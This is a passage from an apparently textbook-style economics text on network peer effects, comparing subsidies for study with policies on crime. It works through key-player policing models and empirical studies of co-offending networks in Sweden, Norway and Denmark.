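Middling students may also have connected the weak students with the strong ones, like the person in the centre of the line, or helped the weak students directly. The original estimates would have missed this, and Carrell and colleagues can't rule it out.

The models in earlier sections take the network as given, which may be harmless when incentives change only slightly. But the Academy changed which students were available as friends, and the friendships changed too. A school that wants weak students to benefit from strong ones may have to give the two groups a reason to work together, for example by pairing them for a project, and then check whether they do.

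### Which effort to subsidise

The case for a subsidy is strongest for keeping teenagers in school until they finish, because this reduces crime. That benefit goes to people outside the classroom, and it doesn't depend on whether students help, copy or compete with each other, or on the uncertain estimates of how graduates affect other people's wages. Most countries already pay for secondary school, so further subsidies make sense only where the remaining costs, such as lost earnings, still lead students to drop out.

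Helping other students to learn also deserves support, because it benefits them directly. The original estimates from the Academy suggest that weak students have the most to gain. Paying a student to teach a classmate is safer than paying her to study more alone, since studying alone helps her classmate only if their efforts are complements or she shares what she learns.

The case for a subsidy is weakest for private tutoring that prepares students for a competitive exam. If the number of places is fixed and the tutoring teaches little of lasting use, a subsidy makes competing for them more expensive for everyone. A tax or a less competitive admissions system would do more good.

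Most studying both improves a student's rank and teaches her something useful to others. An hour of mathematics may help her overtake a rival and also make her a better engineer. In the example of two competing students, another unit of work by one lowers the other's payoff by 0.71 in equilibrium. If that unit is worth more than 0.71 to people outside the competition, both students study too little, even though each would like the other to do less. Estimates of how strongly students respond to each other can't show whether they study too much or too little. A government would also need to know how much of what students learn for an exam is still useful to others once the places have been filled.

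## Crime: the same feedback, the opposite policy

Offenders who know each other affect one another much as friends who study together do. One person's crime gives her associates more reason to offend and, in the standard model, also makes them better off. The case for reducing crime therefore rests on the harm to victims, who are outside the network. In this section, welfare may include offenders, victims or both, as stated in each case.

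### Why one person's crime encourages another's

Crimes can be complements for several reasons. Jackson and colleagues mention that offenders learn from each other, serve as role models and create opportunities for each other, and that some crimes, such as drug trafficking, require a team. The model in Jackson and Zenou's survey instead assumes that active associates make an offender harder to catch.

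The model builds on Gary Becker's 1968 theory that offenders weigh what they gain from crime against the punishment they expect. If we leave out competition between offenders, person i's payoff is:

u_i = b a_i − ½a_i² − F a_i × (1 − c × sum of her associates' crime)

Here a_i is how much crime she commits and b is what she gains from each unit. F is her expected punishment per unit (the chance of being caught times the penalty) if she has no active associates. Each unit of crime by an associate lowers the chance of being caught by a fraction c, though never below zero.

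Multiplying out the last term gives the standard payoff, with a standalone gain of b − F and an interaction strength of φ = F × c. If b = 3, F = 2 and c = 0.125, this is the line with φ = 0.25, where the centre commits 1.71 units of crime in equilibrium and each end commits 1.43. The centre expects 64% of the punishment per unit of crime that she would expect if she acted alone, and each end expects 79%.

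Jackson and Zenou also let all offenders compete, for example for the same targets, which makes crimes by people who aren't associates substitutes. Even associates' crimes could be substitutes if the amount to steal were limited, but Lindquist and Zenou (2019), in *Crime and Networks*, consider complements the more relevant case in practice.

### Who is counted

If only the three offenders' payoffs count, the externality is positive and they commit too little crime. Their joint payoff is highest when the centre does 4 and each end does 3, so a gang leader who collected everyone's gains would want more than twice the equilibrium amount of crime.

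Now suppose each unit of crime harms victims by h. Victims make no choices in this game, so the equilibrium stays the same. If welfare includes the victims as well as the criminals, the optimum is (1 − h) × 4 for the centre and (1 − h) × 3 for each end. Optimal total crime is therefore 10 × (1 − h), compared with 4.57 in equilibrium, so total crime is too high only if h is above about 0.54.

| Who counts | Optimum (centre, ends) | Corrective payment per unit (centre, ends) |
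|---|---|---|
| **Offenders only** | 4, 3 | subsidies of 1.5 and 1 |
| **Everyone, h = 0.55** | 1.8, 1.35 | subsidy of 0.13, penalty of 0.10 |
| **Everyone, h = 0.8** | 0.8, 0.6 | penalties of 0.5 and 0.6 |
| **Victims only** | 0, 0 | penalties of at least 1 |

When h is 0.55, the ends do too much and the centre does too little. In equilibrium, another unit by the centre benefits the other offenders by 0.71, which is more than it harms victims, while another unit by an end benefits them by only 0.43, which is less. The rule that with complements everyone errs in the same direction doesn't apply here, because it requires all externalities to have the same sign.

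When h is 0.8, everyone commits too much crime. Setting the right penalty for each person raises welfare from −0.15 to 0.20, and a single penalty of 0.57 for everyone achieves 99% of that gain. The centre's penalty is lower than the ends' because her crime helps two other offenders, which counts as a benefit in this calculation.

It also assumes that the penalties are fines, which transfer money to someone else. If they are prison terms that are just as bad for offenders, nobody receives what the offenders lose, and welfare falls to −0.92, far below its level without any penalty. A penalty of 1 avoids this loss because nobody commits a crime, so nobody is punished. Real deterrence is never complete, so anyone who counts offenders' welfare has to weigh the crime that prison prevents against the suffering and expense it causes.

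Becker counted offenders' gains when he calculated the social cost of crime. One argument for doing so is that some offences do more good than harm. A lost hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a snowstorm gains far more than the owner loses, and a penalty harsh enough to stop her would be a mistake. Another argument is that if we ignore the gains from anything illegal, we can't use welfare to judge whether it should be illegal. A government that bans a harmless activity could then claim to be raising welfare whenever it enforces the ban.

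The economist George Stigler objected in 1970 that there was no sign that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gets out of the crime. On this view, a sadist's pleasure, however intense, is no reason to punish him less. The lower penalty for criminals at the centre of the network illustrates the problem with counting such gains, since few people would accept that a burglar deserves leniency for being useful to other burglars.

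A middle position ignores what offenders gain from harming others, so that cruelty is not rewarded, but still counts their suffering in prison as a harm. It needs an exception for cases like the hiker's, which the law can make by allowing necessity as a defence.

In the line, the disagreement matters only if h is below 1. When h is at least 1, victims lose at least as much from a unit of crime as an offender working alone gains from her first, so the optimum is zero even if offenders' gains count in full. Most theft probably falls in this range, because stolen goods tend to be worth less to the thief than to the owner, and victims also suffer fear and disruption. The disagreement matters more for offences with small or uncertain harms, such as illegal parking. Lindquist and Zenou report that Becker became interested in crime when he was short of time and decided that an illegal parking space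 was worth the risk of a fine.

### The key player

Police can't fine offenders by the unit, but they can arrest particular people. The key player is the person whose removal lowers total crime most. Ballester and colleagues prove that removing person i lowers it by:

b_i² / m_ii

Here b_i is her Katz-Bonacich centrality and m_ii is her diagonal entry in the inverse matrix (I − φG)⁻¹. The formula gives the weighted number of paths that pass through her. The numerator multiplies the weighted number of paths that end at her by the weighted number that start at her. This product counts a path more than once if it returns to her, and dividing by m_ii, the weighted number of paths from her back to herself, corrects for this.

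In the line with φ at 0.25, m_ii is 1.14 for the centre and 1.07 for each end. Removing the centre therefore lowers total crime by 1.71²/1.14 = 2.57, and removing an end lowers it by 1.43²/1.07 = 1.90. We can check this by recalculating crime after each removal. Without the centre, the ends have no associates and commit 1 unit of crime each, so the total falls from 4.57 to 2. Without one end, the remaining two commit 1.33 units each, so the total falls to 2.67.

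The most active offender isn't always the key player. An example by Ballester and colleagues has two groups of five offenders, and everyone in a group knows everyone else in it. An eleventh offender, the bridge, knows two people in each group. The table shows how much crime each person commits and how much total crime falls if the police remove her.

| | Own crime, φ = 0.1 | Fall in total, φ = 0.1 | Own crime, φ = 0.2 | Fall in total, φ = 0.2 |
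|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bridge** | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| **Each of the bridge's four contacts** | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| **Each of the other six** | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The bridge's contacts have five associates each and the bridge has four, so the contacts are the most active. They are also the best targets when φ is 0.1, but when φ is 0.2 the bridge is the key player, because much of the crime comes from feedback between the groups. Without her, the members of each group encourage only one another, and everyone left has a crime level of 5.

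Removing the bridge, however, lowers crime by only 3% more than removing one of her contacts, and she is the key player only when φ is above about 0.19, close to the limit of 0.213 at which the model stops having an equilibrium. According to Jackson and colleagues, studies of American teenagers and Swedish adult offenders found that 20–30% of the most active offenders were not key players, so police who arrested the most active person would usually arrest the key player.

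Choosing several targets one at a time can be a more serious mistake. With φ at 0.2, if police arrest the bridge first, their best second arrest is any member of either group, which leaves total crime at 35. If they instead arrest one of the bridge's contacts in each group, total crime falls to 24.4. This leaves the bridge in place but makes both groups smaller and weakens the links between them.

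Police or social workers could also try to separate associates without removing anyone. In the line, cutting one link lowers total crime by 0.90, about half as much as removing the person at that end, because she still commits 1 unit of crime on her own. *Delinquent Networks* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2010) analyses policies that target links, and its model also allows offenders to take legal jobs instead of committing crime.

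An arrest can reduce crime much more when offenders have the option of a legal job. Suppose each person in the line can earn 0.6 from a job instead of committing crime. In equilibrium the centre gets 1.47 from crime and each end gets 1.02, so all three may remain offenders. If the police remove the centre, the ends get only 0.5 each from crime, and both take jobs. Total crime then falls by 4.57, compared with 2.57 if no jobs were available. If the police remove an end, the other two get 0.89 each from crime and continue offending.

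With these wages there is also an equilibrium in which all three have jobs from the start, because anyone who was the only one to turn to crime would get just 0.5. A group can therefore be stuck in crime just as friends can be stuck on a platform they would rather leave, although here the offenders prefer the equilibrium with crime.

### Do offenders really influence each other?

Edward Glaeser, Bruce Sacerdote and José Scheinkman were among the first economists to look for such influence, in *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996). In their model, people live around a circle, where some copy their neighbours and the rest decide for themselves. Copying makes crime rates vary more from city to city. Suppose each of a city's 100,000 people has a 5% chance of committing a crime. If they all decide independently, the city's crime rate will typically be within about 0.07 percentage points of 5%.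 If they copy each other in groups of 100, the typical deviation is ten times as large.

Crime rates varied across American cities much more than differences in local conditions seemed to explain. From this, Glaeser and his co-authors inferred that people influence each other most in petty crime, less in more serious crime and hardly at all in murder and rape. But unmeasured differences between cities, such as how well the police work, would also make crime rates vary, so this is only indirect evidence of influence.

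Surveys that ask teenagers to name their friends give more direct evidence of the mechanism. Jackson and Zenou cite several studies of American adolescents in which the link between a teenager's delinquency and her friends' depended on her centrality and on how densely connected the friends were. Friends may influence each other, but delinquents may also choose each other as friends. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), which reviews research on people before turning to AI agents, reports that both explanations have support, and that studies designed to separate them find weaker influence than earlier estimates implied.

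For adults, police records show who has been suspected of committing crimes together. In *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, Lindquist and Zenou used Swedish records to estimate an interaction strength of 0.17. This implies a social multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.17) = 1.2 in a group where everyone has one co-offender, and about 2 where everyone has three. In the second group, a policy that would cut crime by 5% without feedback would cut it by about 10%.

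In Sweden, people who sometimes offend with others account for up to three quarters of all convictions. They also commit most of the solo crimes, so networks may matter even though most adult convictions are for crimes that people commit alone.

The best evidence comes from events that remove an offender for reasons unrelated to her associates' behaviour. In *Spillovers in Criminal Networks*, Lindquist, Patacchini and colleagues (2024) studied 108,018 people whom the Swedish police suspected of committing a crime with someone else between 2010 and 2012. During those years 679 of them died, mostly from accidents, illness or suicide. They left out 30 deaths from assault, since those could be part of a conflict that also affected other people's crimes.

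| Distance from the person who died | Change in suspected offences |
|---|---|
| **One step (co-offenders)** | −47% |
| **Two steps** | −15% |
| **Three steps** | −8% |

The effect fades with distance, as the path-counting formula predicts. In the line, removing one end lowers the centre's crime by 22% and the other end's by 7%. The effect therefore shrinks by about two thirds from one step to two, as it does in Sweden. Grief might explain part of the fall among direct co-offenders, but it is less convincing for people who may never have met the person who died.

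The 47% fall is much larger than the earlier estimate of φ, 0.17, would suggest, since in a pair one person's death should then lower the other's crime by 17%. Part of the difference may come from how the study defines a link. Two people are co-offenders because the police suspected them of the same crime while both were alive, so the record before a death always includes at least one offence, and recorded crime could fall afterwards even if the death had no effect. Lindquist and colleagues found no effect when they reassigned the deaths at random, which counts against this explanation but rules it out only if the reassigned deaths also came after a shared offence.

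Solo offences by direct co-offenders also fell, by 31%. Losing a partner automatically prevents crimes with that partner but doesn't prevent someone from offending alone, so the survivors seem to have lost information, help or encouragement as well.

The study also tested whom the police should target. Removing someone with many direct co-offenders lowered total offences more than three times as much as removing someone with few, and about twice as much as removing one of the most active offenders. Choosing targets by their number of co-offenders worked better than using a measure that also includes how well connected those co-offenders are. We would expect this if feedback fades quickly with distance, as it does in the eleven-person example with φ at 0.1. The count is also easier for the police to use because it doesn't require estimating φ.

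### Prison, new ties and replacements

A prison sentence also removes someone from a network, but only temporarily, and it may frighten their associates. Norwegian courts assign criminal cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more likely than others to send defendants to prison. *Incarceration Spillovers in Criminal and Family Networks* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) used this to compare otherwise similar defendants who faced stricter or more lenient judges. When a defendant went to prison, the chance of being charged with a crime fell by 51 percentage points for members of his criminal network and by 32 points for his younger brothers.

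These are effects over four years, according to Korme's (2018) announcement of the study. Simple comparisons misleadingly suggest that having an associate in prison slightly raises a person's own risk of being charged, probably because people whose associates go to prison tend to be more involved in crime to begin with. Bhuller and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but its results apply only to defendants whose sentence depended on which judge they got. They may not hold for people whom every judge, or no judge, would imprison.

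The Norwegian results don't show whether associates stopped offending because they had lost a partner or because they feared the same punishment. The Swedish deaths help separate these explanations, since an accident or a heart attack doesn't make anyone more afraid of prison. Losing a partner therefore seems to reduce offending even without deterrence.

Prison can also create new ties, which would partly undo these gains. In Norway, some former prisoners go on to commit crimes with people they met inside, and serving time alongside more experienced offenders makes people more likely to reoffend. Damm and Gorinas, in *Prison as a Criminal School*, studied the entire Danish prison population and found that serving time with people who had committed the same kind of crime made prisoners more likely to repeat it, but prisoners generally didn't move into new kinds of crime. The reinforcing effect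 appeared in crimes that take planning, skill and contacts, such as drug dealing, theft and burglary.

Charges can fall among a prisoner's old associates while reoffending rises among his fellow inmates. Bhuller and colleagues followed the network a defendant had before prison, so their estimate leaves out crimes he later encourages among people he met in prison. Prisons could reduce this reoffending by separating inmates who specialise in the same type of crime.

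Members of an old network may also repair it after a removal. The key-player formula assumes that those who remain can change how much crime they commit, but not whom they work with. When Al Capone went to prison in 1932, Frank Nitti took over and the Chicago Mafia continued to grow. Lindquist and Zenou contrast this with smuggling rings and gangs of car thieves, which rely on brokers whose skills and contacts are hard to replace. Removing a leader can even increase violence if the others fight to replace him, or if he had been restraining them.

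*The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) simulates this kind of repair in a model fitted to Dutch police data. Many of the simulated networks returned to their original state after arrests, particularly when the police chose people at random. Arresting the brokers who connect different parts of the network reduced crime at first, but the effect didn't last.

After the Swedish deaths, by contrast, survivors didn't fully replace the people they had lost, and the average number of co-offenders in the affected networks fell by 24%. For ordinary offenders, most of whom belong to very small networks, this is stronger evidence than a simulation. It is less informative about organisations like the Mafia, where someone is usually ready to take a leader's place.

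Lindquist and colleagues conclude that helping offenders to leave crime or move away could reduce crime permanently. The evidence is stronger for helping them to leave crime, because someone who moves to another town, unlike someone who dies, can find new associates and encourage crime there.

Targeting individuals may also be the wrong approach if offenders mainly want to conform to their group. As in the conformity model of education, each person then follows the average behaviour of her associates, and in a large group removing one person hardly changes that average. Lindquist and Zenou argue that policy should instead address the whole group. Boston tried this in 1996 with Operation Ceasefire. The police told gangs that every member would be held to account for violence by any member, and youth homicides fell significantly.

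A later review of 23 evaluations of similar programmes, nearly all in American cities, found that the programmes seem to reduce crime, but that studies with better comparison groups find much smaller effects than the original Boston evaluation. The approach also depends on a gang being able to control its members. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis of the city's gangs found little cohesion, and the police there focused on individuals instead.

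### Deterring crime and subsidising study

In the line with φ at 0.25, feedback multiplies the effect of a penalty on total crime by about 1.5, just as it does the effect of a study subsidy on total study. The best person to target in both cases is the one at the centre. The police would most want to remove her as an offender, and a school would most want to keep her from dropping out, since total study would fall by 2.57 without her.

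This feedback may amplify the effect of harsher sentences less than that of other kinds of deterrence. In Jackson and Zenou's model, φ is F × c, so a harsher sentence makes the protection that associates provide more valuable. In the line, raising F by 5% reduces total crime from 4.57 to 4.23. If φ stayed at 0.25, total crime would fall to 4.11, so the rise in φ removes about a quarter of the effect. Better legal wages don't have this drawback, because associates can't protect an offender from losing the wages she gives up by not working. If associates instead help by sharing skills or information, φ doesn't depend on the sentence, and the full multiplier applies to harsher sentences.

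If a government wants as little crime as possible, it needs to know less to set a policy on crime than on study. The best amount of study depends heavily on φ, and a subsidy based on too high an estimate can do more harm than good. But a penalty larger than the standalone gain from crime reduces crime to zero for any φ at which the model has an equilibrium. The possible error is also limited, because crime can only fall from its equilibrium level to zero, while the best amount of study can be many times the equilibrium amount.

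The direction of policy depends more on whose welfare is counted for crime than it does for study. A student's work usually benefits both her friends and people outside the school, so counting more people strengthens the case for a subsidy, except where students compete for rank. An offender's crimes benefit her associates but harm everyone else. Someone who looked only at the network would recommend subsidising both activities, because both have complements and positive externalities within it.

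Policies that change the network rather than incentives also need to distinguish between studying and crime. If the two people at the ends of the line get to know each other, total activity rises from 4.57 to 6, whether the activity is studying or stealing. A youth club or a new school can therefore increase studying or delinquency, depending on whom it brings together and what they do there.

Many teenagers can either study or commit crime, and time spent on one isn't available for the other. Lindquist and Zenou describe a model in which removing an offender leads her associates to commit less crime and study more, which encourages their friends to study. Keeping a teenager in school could also lead her friends to study more and commit less crime, without the cost of prison or the new criminal ties that people form there. The earlier evidence that schooling reduces arrests is consistent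 with this, but it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from teenagers influencing each other.
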